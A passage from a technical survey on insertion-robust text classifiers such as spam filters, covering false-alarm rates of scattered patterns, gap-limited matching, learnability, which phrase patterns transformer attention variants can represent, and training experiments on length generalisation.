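For random text, we can calculate how often this happens. Suppose a text has *n* tokens, each drawn independently and with equal probability from a vocabulary of *k*, and the rule looks for *m* given tokens in order. Read the text from left to right, waiting for the first token of the pattern, then for the second, and so on. At each position, the chance of finding the token we are waiting for is 1/*k*, whatever came before. If we extend the pattern with arbitrary further tokens so that the waiting never stops, the number of successes in *n* positions has a binomial distribution. As Angluin and colleagues showed, the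 chance that the text contains the pattern is therefore

P(Binomial(n, 1/k) ≥ m).

This chance doesn't depend on which tokens the pattern consists of. For a pattern of three tokens and a vocabulary of 1,000, the results are:

| Length of the text | Chance that it contains the three tokens in order | Expected number of exact phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 1.4% | 0.0000005 |
| 1,000 tokens | 8% | 0.000001 |
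| 5,000 tokens | 88% | 0.000005 |

The robust rule might be acceptable for texts of 500 tokens, but at 5,000 tokens it flags most harmless texts, even though only about one text in 200,000 contains the exact phrase.

A longer phrase causes fewer false alarms, but it has to be a good deal longer than *n*/*k*, the average number of successes. At 5,000 tokens, where *n*/*k* is 5, the phrase needs 12 tokens to bring the false alarm rate below 1%. Smaller units increase the number of false alarms. "Free prize" is ten bytes long, including the space, and 5,000 random bytes contain any given ten bytes in order more than 99% of the time. Resisting characters inserted inside words therefore causes far more false alarms than resisting inserted words. A longer blocklist also causes more false alarms. If a filter has 100 patterns of three tokens each, a random text of 500 tokens contains 1.4 of them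 on average.

In real texts, unlike random tokens, some words are far more common than others, and a pattern of common words turns up sooner. Three words that each make up 1% of a text have an 88% chance of appearing in order within 500 tokens, while three words ten times rarer have the same chance within 5,000.

Words also depend on one another, and the effect of this is harder to estimate. Flajolet and colleagues counted scattered letter patterns in Shakespeare's works. In their first two examples, the counts were typically within about 5% of what a model with independent letters predicts. They suggest that the freedom in spacing largely cancels out the correlations between letters. This is encouraging for the binomial model, but it concerns letters, and words cluster by topic. A newsletter about a school raffle is likely to use "claim", "free" and "prize" several times each, so the false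 alarms would probably fall mostly on legitimate texts about the same subject as the spam. The designer can measure the actual rate by running the subsequence check on a sample of legitimate mail.

People who monitor computer systems for intruders have the same problem, because the steps of an attack appear in the logs with other events in between. Gwadera, Atallah and Szpankowski (2005) warn in *Reliable detection of episodes in event sequences* that a long enough sequence of events will almost certainly contain any given subsequence. Flajolet and colleagues make a related point about the "Bible codes", hidden messages that some people claimed to have found in the Bible. They argue that with enough freedom in spacing and spelling, any pattern chosen in advance is likely to appear in any text.

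For intrusion detection, Flajolet and colleagues propose counting how often the pattern occurs and raising an alarm only above a threshold. In 5,000 random tokens, a three-token pattern occurs about 21 times on average, counting every choice of positions. They proved that the count is approximately normally distributed in long texts, so an analyst can calculate a threshold that the count in random text will rarely exceed. *Hidden Words Statistics for Large Patterns* (Janson and Szpankowski, 2020) extended this result to patterns whose length grows with the text, but more slowly than the cube root of the text's length.

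Counting matches doesn't help much against insertion attacks, though. Inserting tokens never lowers the count, so a rule with a fixed threshold is robust. But doubling the length of a text multiplies the expected number of three-token matches by about eight, so a threshold that suits short messages is far too low for long ones. If the threshold rises with length, the attacker can raise it by padding the message. And a spam message that offers a free prize once may contain the pattern only once, well below any threshold that allows for chance matches.

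### Limiting the gaps

Another compromise is to allow at most *r* inserted tokens in each gap of the phrase. There are at most *n* positions for the first token of a match and *r* + 1 for each of the other *m* − 1 tokens. In random text, each choice of positions holds the right tokens with probability 1/*k*ᵐ, so the expected number of accidental matches is at most

n(r + 1)^(m−1) / k^m.

The chance of a false alarm can't be higher than this number. For three tokens, a vocabulary of 1,000 and a text of 5,000 tokens:

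| Tokens allowed in each gap | Expected accidental matches | Insertions needed to break up one exact phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact phrase) | 0.000005 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 101 |
| Any number | 21 | No number is enough |

With a limit of ten, at most about one random text in 1,650 causes a false alarm, compared with 88 in 100 without a limit. The limit is worthwhile if insertions hurt the attacker. For example, eleven visible words between "free" and "prize" make an offer hard to read. But if the attacker can hide the words from the recipient, inserting 101 is little harder than inserting 11.

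The rule guarantees that a text containing the exact phrase stays flagged after any ten insertions, but this guarantee doesn't extend to every text the rule flags. Some flagged texts already have ten tokens in a gap, and one more token there can remove the flag.

A better rule for resisting a fixed total of ten insertions looks for the three tokens, in order, within a window of 13 tokens. It flags exactly the texts that an attacker could make with up to ten insertions from a text containing the phrase. Ten insertions can stretch the phrase to at most 13 tokens, and if the three tokens occur in order within such a window, deleting at most ten others restores the phrase. Once the first token is in place, the other two can be placed in 66 ways, compared with 121 under the limit of ten per gap. The window rule thus roughly halves the expected number of accidental matches, to 0.0003, and an attacker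 still needs 11 insertions to hide an exact phrase from it.

The designer can also restrict what the gaps contain instead of how long they are. Day, Kosche and colleagues (2022) study both kinds of restriction in *Subsequences With Gap Constraints*. For example, a rule could allow any number of invisible characters between "free" and "prize" but no visible words. It would still detect the phrase after any insertion of invisible characters, with the same false alarms as an exact search on text stripped of them. It fails if the attacker uses an invisible character that the designer forgot or inserts an ordinary word.

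Matching takes more computation when gaps are limited. Without a limit, a program can always take the first "free" it finds and then look for "prize". Suppose the rule allows one word in between and the text is "free tickets and a free prize". The first "free" is too far from "prize", but the second is right next to it. The program therefore has to keep track of several possible matches. If the limits restrict only the length of each gap, Day and colleagues' method takes time proportional to the length of the text multiplied by the number of gaps.

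They also show that no method can be substantially faster in general unless a widely used conjecture is false. The conjecture is that comparing all pairs is close to the fastest way to find two vectors of zeros and ones, one from each of two lists, that have no 1 in the same place. This limit holds even with a vocabulary of four tokens and gaps of at most six. Kosche and colleagues report a similar limit for matching within a window.

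This hardly matters for a spam filter. A three-word pattern has two gaps, so a message of 5,000 words takes on the order of 10,000 steps. It could matter for a malware scanner that looks for patterns of several hundred bytes in files of many megabytes.

Some questions about gap-limited rules are much harder than matching. For example, an auditor might want to know whether two texts contain exactly the same patterns of a given length, because no rule based on those patterns could tell such texts apart. Efficient methods exist for ordinary subsequences. Day and colleagues prove that with limited gaps the problem is NP-complete, even with two letters and small fixed limits, so there is probably no efficient method for all cases.

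### Learning a scattered pattern from examples

Often the designer has labelled texts but no pattern, and has to learn one from them. The number of examples needed to do this reliably grows in proportion to the VC dimension, the usual measure of how flexible a type of rule is. The VC dimension is the largest number of texts that rules of that type can label in every possible way.

The VC dimension of exact-phrase search is small. If searches for phrases of *m* tokens can label *d* texts in all 2ᵈ possible ways, each labelling needs a different phrase. Each text is flagged in half of the labellings, so it must contain 2^(d−1) different phrases. But a text of *n* tokens contains at most *n* − *m* + 1 phrases of that length, so *d* is at most log₂(*n* − *m* + 1) + 1. For texts of 5,000 tokens, *d* is at most 13, whatever the phrase length. Golovnev, Göös and colleagues (2017) give this argument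 in *String Matching* and prove a similar limit for phrases of any length up to a maximum.

A text can contain far more scattered patterns (subsequences) than phrases, so the same argument gives no such limit for them. DiCicco and Reichman proved that for patterns of *m* letters over a two-letter alphabet, the VC dimension is between *m*/5 and *m*, as long as the texts are at least a fifth longer than the pattern. For a pattern of 500 letters, it is at least 100, compared with at most 13 for a phrase of 500 letters in a text of 5,000.

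One of their examples shows why longer patterns are more flexible. It uses three texts of three blocks each:

- 100 010 010
- 010 100 010
- 010 010 100

The pattern also has three blocks, each either 00 or 010. A 00 block fits into both kinds of text block, but a 010 block doesn't fit into 100. Choosing 010 for the first block of the pattern therefore excludes the first text, and the second and third blocks work the same way for the second and third texts. The three choices are independent, so for each of the eight possible groups of texts, there is a pattern that picks out exactly that group. With each additional block, the same construction works for one more text.

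The matches in this construction never skip more than one letter at a time. Limiting the gaps can therefore remove nearly all accidental matches in random text without making a long pattern much easier to learn.

For short patterns, the difference is much smaller. A vocabulary of 1,000 gives a billion three-token patterns, whether or not the tokens have to be adjacent. Labelling 30 texts in every possible way would take more than a billion patterns, so the VC dimension is at most 29 in both cases. A standard bound that uses only the number of possible rules also gives the same number of labelled texts for both. If some three-token rule labels every text correctly, then with 95% probability, any three-token rule that fits all of about 2,400 labelled texts will have an error rate below 1% on new texts from the same source.

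Finding a rule that fits the examples is a separate problem. An exact phrase must be a substring of every flagged example, and a text of 200 tokens has at most 20,100 substrings, so a program can try them all. Golovnev and colleagues show that this approach is efficient in general. For a scattered pattern of three tokens, the same text has about 1.3 million candidates, which a program can still check, but the number soon becomes too large for longer patterns. Angluin and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any subsequence occurs in all the flagged examples and in none of the unflagged ones, even when there are only two flagged examples.

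The paper's efficient method for uniformly random strings finds the pattern one token at a time. In each text, it finds the first place where the part of the pattern found so far is complete, then looks at the next token. The pattern's next token appears there more often in flagged texts than in unflagged ones. According to the paper, the method and its analysis depend strongly on the uniform distribution, so there is little reason to expect it to work on ordinary mail.

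Better-chosen examples can make learning much easier. Mousawi and colleagues consider a learner who submits a text and receives the verdict along with one of the most similar texts that got the opposite verdict. If the rule is a single pattern, the learner can find it with one question by submitting the empty text, because the closest flagged text is the pattern itself. But even with these questions, the learner can't always tell whether a list has one pattern or two, for the same reason as with ordinary tests.

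## Which contiguous patterns a transformer can represent

A designer who only has to resist text added at the ends can still use exact phrases like "free prize" if the classifier's architecture can represent them. Many recent text classifiers are transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. Whether a transformer can detect a phrase depends on design details that people usually choose for other reasons.

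### Attention, masks and precision

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then updates all the vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of the vectors at other positions. A small network then processes each position's vector separately. If S(n, m) is the score that the network computes for positions *n* and *m* from their vectors, then the weight of *m* in the average for *n* is

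exp S(n, m) / Σ exp S(n, i),

where the sum runs over all positions *i* that *n* may attend to. A layer usually has several attention operations side by side, called heads, each with its own scores.

In most language models, a causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones. To classify a text, the designer can put an end marker after the last token and compute the class from the marker's final vector. With global attention, the marker can attend to every token.

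The weighted average does not depend on token order, so most models use positional encodings, which are extra numbers that depend on each token's position. Computers store numbers with fixed precision, so every number in the network comes from a finite set.

### Two operators for earlier tokens

Temporal logic, which logicians developed to reason about events in time, can also describe patterns in text. A formula is true or false at each position. The simplest formulas name the token at that position, and "and", "or" and "not" combine formulas into larger ones. Two operators refer to earlier positions:

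- P φ is true if the formula φ is true at some earlier position.
- Y φ is true if φ is true at the position just before.

A text satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the end marker. A subsequence and a phrase then differ by a single operator:

- P(*b* and P *a*) means that *a* comes somewhere before *b*.
- P(*b* and Y *a*) means that *a* comes directly before *b*.

For example, "claim your free garden prize today" satisfies P(prize and P free) but not P(prize and Y free). More nesting gives longer patterns, such as P(*c* and Y(*b* and Y *a*)) for the phrase *abc*.

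### Global attention alone

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, studied transformers with fixed precision, global attention, no positional encodings and a strict causal mask, which stops a position from attending to itself. They proved that these transformers recognise exactly the sets of texts that formulas with P but without Y can define.

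A formula can be turned into a network by reserving one number in each vector for each part of the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For "P free", an attention head attends equally to all earlier positions that hold "free" and averages their values, which are all 1, so the result is 1 if there is at least one such position.

The first layer fails when it attends to too many positions, because each attention weight becomes so small that it rounds to zero. Suppose that happens above 1,000 positions. A second layer solves this by attending only to the occurrences of "free" where the first layer correctly gave 1. At most 1,000 occurrences qualify, so their weights don't round to zero. The network combines the two layers' results with "or", because a text with a single "free" needs the first layer's result.

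In the other direction, each number in the network has finitely many possible values, so one formula per value can describe it. The averages depend on how many earlier positions have certain values, but with fixed precision, only counts up to some limit matter, and P can express those. For example, P(free and P free) means that "free" has occurred at least twice.

No formula with only P can define "contains the phrase *ab*" if the vocabulary has a third token. The smallest finite automaton for this phrase has three states:

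| Current state | If *a* comes next | If *b* comes next | If another token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Just after *a* | Start | Start |
| Just after *a* | Just after *a* | Found | Start |
| Found | Found | Found | Found |

Li and Cotterell proved that P can define a set exactly when the set's smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. Here, a third token takes the automaton from "Just after *a*" back to "Start", so P can't define the set. The automaton for the subsequence "*a* … *b*" stays in its current state when a third token arrives, so P can define that pattern. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, the last column and the loop both disappear. Every longer phrase produces a similar loop if the vocabulary contains a token outside the phrase, as real vocabularies do.

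Another result in Li and Cotterell's paper leads to specific texts that such a formula confuses:

- "free the free the free the prize"
- "free the free the free the free prize"

Only the second text contains "free prize", but every formula that nests P at most three deep classifies both texts the same way. Deeper formulas also fail to distinguish longer texts of the same form.

P can still detect exact phrases at the start of a text. A formula can identify each position by how many positions come before it, so it can require that the text open with "free prize". But P can't define the texts that end with "prize".

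### Adding local attention

With local attention, each position can attend only to the *k* tokens just before it. Designers use it mainly to save computation, because the cost of global attention grows with the square of the text's length. It sometimes improves accuracy as well, which Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, set out to explain. They write Y≤k φ when φ is true at one or more of the *k* preceding positions. Without positional encodings, they proved:

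- If every head uses global attention, the transformer recognises exactly what P can define.
- If every head uses local attention with a window of *k* tokens, it recognises exactly what Y≤k can define.
- If some heads are global and others are local, it recognises exactly what P and Y≤k can define together.

Local attention alone is a poor basis for a spam filter. With five layers and a window of one token, the end marker's vector depends only on the last five tokens, so a spammer could hide any message by appending five harmless words.

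A transformer can detect phrases by combining local and global heads. In the first layer, a one-token local head copies information about the preceding token to each position, so the network can mark every "prize" that directly follows "free". In the second layer, a global head at the end marker checks whether any position has the mark. The same method detects a phrase of *m* tokens with about *m* layers. With a one-token window, these heads together can represent any finite list of phrases, as well as conditions that a given phrase is absent.

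A window of one token is the most expressive kind of local attention. Y can express any wider window, since Y≤2 φ means the same as "Y φ or Y Y φ". A wider window can't express Y because it doesn't record which of its tokens came last. For example, the last two tokens of both "ababab" and "abababa" are one *a* and one *b*. Li and Cotterell proved that for any window wider than one token, even in combination with P, no formula can define the texts that end in *a*.

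Their proof concerns the last token, but a similar argument applies to phrases if the window has at least four tokens. For example, one text could repeat "bac" many times, and a second could be the same text followed by many repetitions of "abc". Only the second contains the phrase *ab*. Except near the beginning, the four tokens before any position in either text include *a*, *b* and *c*. For any given formula with P and Y≤4, if the "bac" and "abc" parts are long enough, the formula has the same truth value on both texts. This argument doesn't cover windows of two or three tokens, and in Li and Cotterell's experiments, some trained models with a window of two learned the phrase.

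A wide window can still represent a gap-limited rule. For example, P(prize and Y≤11 free) flags a text if "free" occurs before "prize" with at most ten tokens between them.

One-token windows can also require many more layers. It may take *k* layers with one-token windows to replace a single layer that has a *k*-token window. A one-token window is therefore not always more expressive when the number of layers is fixed. For example, a 12-layer model can't cover 64 tokens with one-token windows. Li and Cotterell consider this a minor problem because modern language models have many layers.

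### A phrase with invisible characters inside it

Even a transformer that combines global and one-token local attention can't represent some useful rules about neighbouring tokens, such as one that flags "free" followed by "prize" with only invisible characters between them.

The automaton for this rule is the same as for "free prize", except that an invisible character leaves every state unchanged. According to Li and Cotterell's 2026 paper, the combination can't recognise a set if the set's smallest automaton has two different states that lead to each other and a single string takes each of them back to itself. Here, "free" leads from "Start" to "Just after *free*", "garden" leads back, and an invisible character leaves both states unchanged, so the combination can't represent this rule. Intuitively, an attacker can insert enough invisible characters to fill any local window, and global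 attention with P can't establish that nothing else lies between the two words.

Stripping invisible characters before classification turns the rule into a search for "free prize", which the combination can represent. Without this preprocessing step, the architecture can't represent the original rule, no matter how well it is trained.

### Hard attention

Much of the theory concerns hard attention, in which a head copies the vector of the single highest-scoring position instead of taking an average. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with hard attention can't tell whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s, or whether a text's brackets all match. The proof fixes a small share of the tokens so that they receive nearly all the attention, which leaves the output dependent on only a limited number of the other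 tokens. This method can't prove that phrase detection is impossible, because fixing two neighbouring tokens is enough to put the phrase in the text.

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) shows that transformers with hard attention, a strict mask and no positional encodings can recognize the star-free languages and no others. A star-free language is a set of texts that can be built from single tokens using union, concatenation and complement. Exact phrase searches, the rule about invisible characters, and bracket matching up to a fixed depth are all star-free, but checking whether a text has an even number of words is not.

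Phrase detection with hard attention depends on how the head breaks ties between equal scores. If every earlier position has the same score, a head that favours the nearest position copies the preceding token, which is what Y requires. A head that favours the earliest position always copies the first token of the text instead. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unique Hard Attention* that a causally masked transformer that always breaks ties in favour of the earliest position can recognise only what P can define, just like ordinary attention with global heads.

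They argue that the version with earliest-position ties is therefore the better model of real transformers. It may also explain why transformers have trouble finding the most recent of several instructions. Yang and colleagues present hard attention as a step towards understanding real transformers, and point out that trained models often concentrate attention on very few positions. But a proof that hard attention can detect phrases doesn't show that ordinary attention can detect them.

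### Convolutions and positional encodings

A convolutional network detects phrases more directly. It applies the same filter to every run of *m* neighbouring tokens, and max pooling then keeps the highest score. For "free prize", the filter can give one point for "free" in the first position and one for "prize" in the second. Only the exact phrase scores 2, so the maximum is 2 exactly when the text contains it. The filter has separate weights for each position, so a wider window still preserves the order of the tokens, and a single layer can detect a phrase of any fixed length.

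In a transformer, positional encodings can also provide the missing information. Li and Cotterell show that a local window of *k* tokens is as expressive as a one-token window if each position's encoding includes its remainder after division by some *m* ≥ *k*. For example, if *k* and *m* are both 4, the window before position 10 covers positions 6, 7, 8 and 9, which have remainders 2, 3, 0 and 1. Only position 9 has remainder 1, so the head can identify the preceding token. With global attention, the head could also attend to positions 1 and 5, which have the same remainder.

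Position encodings that depend on distance can make global attention behave like local attention. If all tokens start with equal scores and each step back cuts a token's weight to a third, the preceding token gets at least two-thirds of the total weight. If "free" counts as 1 and every other token as 0, the weighted average is above one half exactly when the preceding token is "free". Jerad and colleagues suggest that ALiBi, an encoding that favours recent tokens, may work well partly because it approximates breaking ties in favour of the nearest position.

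Theorists have related sinusoidal and rotary encodings, two other common types, to remainders, but only for rational frequencies, which models don't normally use. Neither type made up for the lack of local attention in Li and Cotterell's trained models.

### How real models differ from the theory

Almost all transformers in use have positional encodings, so the theorem about P doesn't show that they can't detect phrases. They also usually have a non-strict mask, which lets a position attend to itself and makes a model without positional encodings weaker. If a text begins with several copies of the same token, all of those positions get identical vectors in such a model, and Li and Cotterell use this to prove that it can't recognise the texts that begin with "bb". Many text classifiers are based on BERT, which has no causal mask. These models depend entirely on positional encodings for word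 order, and without them would classify "free prize" and "prize free" the same way.

The theorems also require a single choice of weights to classify texts of every length correctly. If no text can exceed a fixed length, P can define every set of texts, because a formula can count positions from the start and list all the places where the phrase might occur. But the formula for finding a phrase becomes deeper as the maximum length grows, and a network that implements it needs more layers.

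Fixed precision may also matter less at ordinary lengths than in the proof. By Li and Cotterell's formula, a head that uses a common 16-bit number format can spread its weight over almost 17 million positions before the weights round to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a particular model with global attention will fail on ordinary emails. The evidence for such failures at practical lengths comes from training experiments, where models without local attention did not learn the phrase reliably. Li and Cotterell count anything short of perfect accuracy as a failure, but a spam filter can be useful even if it makes a few errors.

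### Comparing robust rules with representable ones

A transformer with global attention, a strict mask and no positional encodings can recognise exactly any set of strings that is closed under insertion. This follows from Higman's lemma and Li and Cotterell's theorem about P, although Li and Cotterell don't discuss insertion attacks. By the lemma, a string belongs to such a set if and only if it contains at least one of a finite list of subsequences. A formula with nested P operators can test for each subsequence, and joining these formulas with "or" gives one formula for the whole set.

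The network doesn't always need to represent the whole list. If *s* means "this is a suspicious word", the short formula P(*s* and P(*s* and P *s*)) replaces the billion patterns for "at least three of 1,000 suspicious words".

P can define rules that aren't robust, because its formulas may contain "not", as in "mentions a prize and has no unsubscribe link". Removing local attention and positional encodings therefore doesn't make a transformer robust.

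| Rule | Survives insertion anywhere | Global attention | Global and one-token local attention | Hard attention, nearest-position ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" somewhere before "prize" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions a prize, no unsubscribe link | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact phrase "free prize" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "free" and "prize" with only invisible characters between them | No | No | No | Yes |
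| Even number of words | No | No | No | No |

The three columns on the right show what each architecture can represent with a strict mask, fixed precision and no positional encodings. Global attention can already represent every rule whose flags survive insertion anywhere, so every rule that local attention adds can fail under some insertion. Local attention may still make some of the robust rules easier to learn. Local attention, or another way of identifying the preceding token, becomes useful if attackers can add text only at the ends.

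## What a model learns when the target is out of its reach

Designers often train a classifier on a requirement it can't meet exactly, either because the requirement has violating pairs or because the architecture can't represent it. The trained classifier then gets some texts wrong. If the problem is violating pairs, the designer can calculate the lowest error rate any robust classifier could have. If the problem is the architecture, the best evidence comes from experiments that train models on small artificial patterns and record where they fail.

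### The lowest error rate of a robust classifier

A classifier that keeps its flags under insertion gets at least one text wrong in every violating pair. Its errors therefore include a vertex cover, which is a set that contains at least one text from each pair. If w(x) is the share of texts that are *x*, the lowest possible error rate is

min over vertex covers C of Σ w(x), summed over the texts x in C.

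Suppose that attackers can insert words anywhere, and that a filter's mail includes these four messages:

| Message | Correct verdict | Share of mail |
|---|---|---|
| "claim your prize" | Flag | 6% |
| "confirm your password" | Flag | 2% |
| "never claim your prize or confirm your password by email" | No flag | 3% |
| "never confirm your password by email" | No flag | 1% |

The longer warning contains both scams and the shorter warning contains one, which makes three violating pairs. If the classifier flags all four messages, it is wrong about the two warnings, or 4% of the mail. If it flags only "claim your prize" and the longer warning, it is wrong about 5%. If it flags none, it misses both scams, or 8%. The lowest error rate is therefore 4% if the rest of the mail adds no violating pairs.

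Fei (2026), in *Testing Properties of Edge Distributions*, proves that if the number of possible texts is finite, some robust classifier reaches this minimum, whatever the shares. For insertions, this classifier sets aside the texts in a minimum-weight vertex cover and flags every text that contains one of the remaining harmful texts as a subsequence. It flags none of the remaining harmless texts, because a flagged one would form a violating pair with the harmful text it contains, and the cover includes at least one text from every violating pair.

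The best compromise depends on how common each message is. If the longer warning made up 9% of the mail instead of 3%, flagging everything would misclassify 10% of the mail and missing both scams would still misclassify 8%, so the most accurate robust classifier would let both scams through. A designer who considers a missed scam worse than a false alarm can give the scams more weight in the same formula.

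A program can efficiently find the cover with the smallest total share by solving a minimum cut problem. We can picture the problem as pipes that carry water from a source to each scam, from each scam to the warnings it forms a pair with, and from each warning to a drain. Each pipe at the source or the drain has a capacity equal to its message's share, and the pipes in the middle have no limit. Blocking the pipes from the two warnings to the drain stops the water with the smallest total capacity blocked, which is 4. Each blocked pipe stands for a message that the classifier gets wrong.

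When all texts have equal weight, the minimum number of errors is the largest number of violating pairs that can be chosen without using any text twice. *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (2025) states this for yes/no functions of binary features. *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (2026) states it for numerical scores, where the minimum is the smallest number of scores that must change so that no insertion lowers a score. An auditor can therefore prove a lower limit on errors by presenting such pairs, without examining any classifier.

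The calculation needs correct labels, which are often expensive. *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (Tao, 2025) studies this problem for items described by numerical features. Once every item has a label, finding the best monotone classifier takes polynomial time, but guaranteeing the best one requires a number of labels proportional to the number of items. Accepting an error rate slightly above the minimum can require far fewer labels if most pairs of items are comparable, meaning that one item scores at least as high as the other on every feature. In a mailbox, few messages are subsequences of other messages, so accepting a slightly higher error rate saves few labels.

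A sample of mail can also miss the violating pairs. Fei shows that if there are *n* possible texts and the lowest error rate is ε, a sample on the order of √n/ε texts contains a violating pair with high probability. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are 10¹⁵ five-word messages, so at an error rate of 4% the guarantee requires a sample of roughly 800 million, and far more for longer messages. Finding no pairs in a few thousand labelled emails is therefore weak evidence that a robust classifier can meet the requirement.

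A test set whose texts are all the same length contains no violating pairs, because insertion always makes a text longer. If every text has 40 words, a robust classifier can be perfect by flagging those with the phrase "free prize" and every text of 41 words or more. The minimum is informative only if the weights include the longer texts that people will send.

### What transformers learned in training

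The minimum applies to robust classifiers, but an ordinary transformer isn't guaranteed to be robust. Li and Cotterell (2026) studied what a transformer learns when its architecture can't represent a pattern at every length. They trained small transformers with five layers and eight attention heads on artificial strings of up to 40 tokens, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500 tokens. They trained each model for a million steps on batches of 128 strings. For every combination of pattern and architecture, they ran the training 15 times, once for each pairing of five random seeds and three learning rates.

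Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, and guessing scores about 50%. Li and Cotterell also report the longest perfect length, the length up to which a model made no errors on the test strings. The maximum is 500. The table gives averages over the 15 runs for the phrase *ab* and for the subsequence "*a* … *b*". The models in the "global and local" rows use a one-token window in half of their heads.

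| Positional encoding | Attention | Phrase: accuracy | Phrase: longest perfect length | Subsequence: accuracy | Subsequence: longest perfect length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Global | 56.9% | 61 | 99.0% | 459 |
| None | Global and local | 99.7% | 452 | 100.0% | 484 |
| Rotary | Global | 51.9% | 46 | 88.0% | 279 |
| Rotary | Global and local | 88.3% | 190 | 92.1% | 260 |
| Sinusoidal | Global | 51.2% | 41 | 92.3% | 218 |
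| Sinusoidal | Global and local | 71.4% | 51 | 87.4% | 154 |

Without positional encodings, the global models learned the subsequence almost perfectly but scored little better than guessing on the phrase, with a best run of 61.9%. Yet on average they made no errors on the phrase in texts up to a length of about 61, roughly 1.5 times the longest training text. A designer who tested them only on texts of training length would have concluded that they had learned the phrase.

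These models also didn't learn the nearest robust rule, which flags every string with an *a* somewhere before a *b*. Among 40-token strings over a three-letter alphabet that don't contain the phrase *ab*, only about one in 2,700 has no *a* anywhere before a *b*. The robust rule would therefore wrongly flag nearly all of the negative strings if they were drawn at random. The global models made no errors at that length, so they must have learned a different rule, which is not robust. So an architecture that can't represent a fragile pattern at every length can still learn a fragile approximation to it.

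Positional encodings made the results worse in most cases, even though they give the model information about neighbouring positions. One likely reason is that the models trained on at most 40 positions and then had to handle up to 500. Commercial models usually train on much longer texts, so these results apply more to texts beyond the training length than to ordinary emails. Rotary encodings did help models that combined global heads with a four-token window. Their average accuracy on the phrase rose from 71.9% to 89.3%, and at least one run was perfect up to 500 tokens.

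Li and Cotterell also trained 12-layer models to predict the next token in Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Replacing half of the global heads with one-token local heads reduced perplexity by 11.5 to 69.7 points, depending on the positional encoding. This suggests that the advantage of local heads isn't limited to artificial strings, although they call the experiment a sanity check and warn that larger models might behave differently.

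### A shortcut that average accuracy hides

Models with only local attention and a four-token window scored 96.2% on the phrase, far better than the global models, but their longest perfect length was 0. With five layers and a four-token window, a model's output can depend only on the last 20 tokens. The models may therefore have learned to check whether *ab* occurs in those 20 tokens, which gives the right answer for most long random strings that contain the phrase.

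We can test this explanation by calculating the accuracy it predicts. The number of three-letter strings of length *n* without *ab* follows the recurrence

u(n) = 3u(n − 1) − u(n − 2), with u(0) = 1 and u(1) = 3.

Among strings of 20 tokens, 7.7% don't contain the phrase. If half of the test strings are positive and drawn at random, the model misses 7.7% of that half, for an accuracy of 96.2%. The same calculation works for smaller windows:

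| Local window | Tokens that can affect the verdict | Predicted accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 2 | 10 | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 70.4% | 71.2% |

This rule fits the scores closely, but it is inferred from them, and Li and Cotterell don't report looking for it inside the models. The inference also assumes that the positive strings were random, which the paper doesn't say. In Li and Cotterell's 2025 experiments, each positive string contained the phrase exactly once. If those occurrences were spread evenly over the string, a 20-token rule would score only about 55%. The subsequence task doesn't fit the assumption of random strings either. Twenty random letters almost always contain "*a* … *b*", so a model limited to the last 20 tokens should score nearly 100%, but the reported accuracy was 74.9%.

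By appending 20 harmless tokens, an attacker can defeat whatever rule these models learned. The 96.2% figure applies to strings that were not chosen to evade the model, but an attacker can choose to send only the rare kind of text that the model misses.

A model whose accuracy rounds to 100.0% can still be vulnerable to attack. Local models with a four-token window scored 100.0% on "ends in *a*", but their longest perfect length averaged 78. Each run used 512 test strings at each of 460 lengths, or 235,520 in total, so a model could make more than a hundred errors in a run and still round to 100.0%. A perfect score at one length also doesn't prove that the model is right about every string of that length, because a model that is wrong about one string in a thousand has a 60% chance of making no errors on 512 random ones.

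Something similar happened with a pattern that even global and one-token local heads together can't represent. It matches strings that contain an *a*, with no *c* before the last *a* and no *b* after it. Models that combined global heads with a two-token window scored 99.9% on average, but made their first errors at a string length of about 200. That might be an excellent result for a spam filter if nobody is deliberately searching for messages it misclassifies.

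The way researchers generate strings can also let a model succeed by using a shortcut. Van der Poel and colleagues found this while preparing their benchmark. One of their languages has a 64-letter alphabet and requires every string to contain *aa*. Their generator originally chose each next letter with equal probability among those that could still lead to a valid string. It rarely produced *aa* early on and had to add it at the last moment, so most strings had *aa* at the very end, where a model could find it while ignoring everything else. They changed the generator so that all valid strings of a given length were equally likely.

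### Testing close to the boundary

Random test strings rarely show whether a model has learned the exact pattern or something that usually agrees with it. Van der Poel and colleagues therefore built a harder test from pairs of strings that differ by a single edit (an insertion, deletion or substitution), where one string fits the pattern and the other doesn't. They trained four types of neural network on every language in the benchmark, with three sizes of training set, making 21,600 models in all. The training strings had 20 to 29 tokens, and the longer test strings had 31 to 50.

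| Test strings | Transformers | GRUs |
|---|---|---|
| Short, random | 96.1% | 97.6% |
| Long, random | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Short, one edit apart | 75.8% | 84.5% |
| Long, one edit apart | 69.0% | 84.6% |

GRUs, which read one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory, did best on every test, but their accuracy also fell when the strings were one edit apart. The transformers scored 69.0%, but a model that gives both strings of every pair the same label would score 50%, because it gets one of the two right. If the transformers never got both strings of a pair wrong, they told apart only 38% of the pairs.

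Single edits lowered accuracy by about 16 points on average across all the networks, while longer strings lowered it by about 5. Average accuracy over all tests rose with diminishing returns, from 76.9% with 1,000 training strings to 85.4% with 10,000 and 88.7% with 100,000. The size of the smallest automaton for a language was only weakly related to how well the networks learned it.

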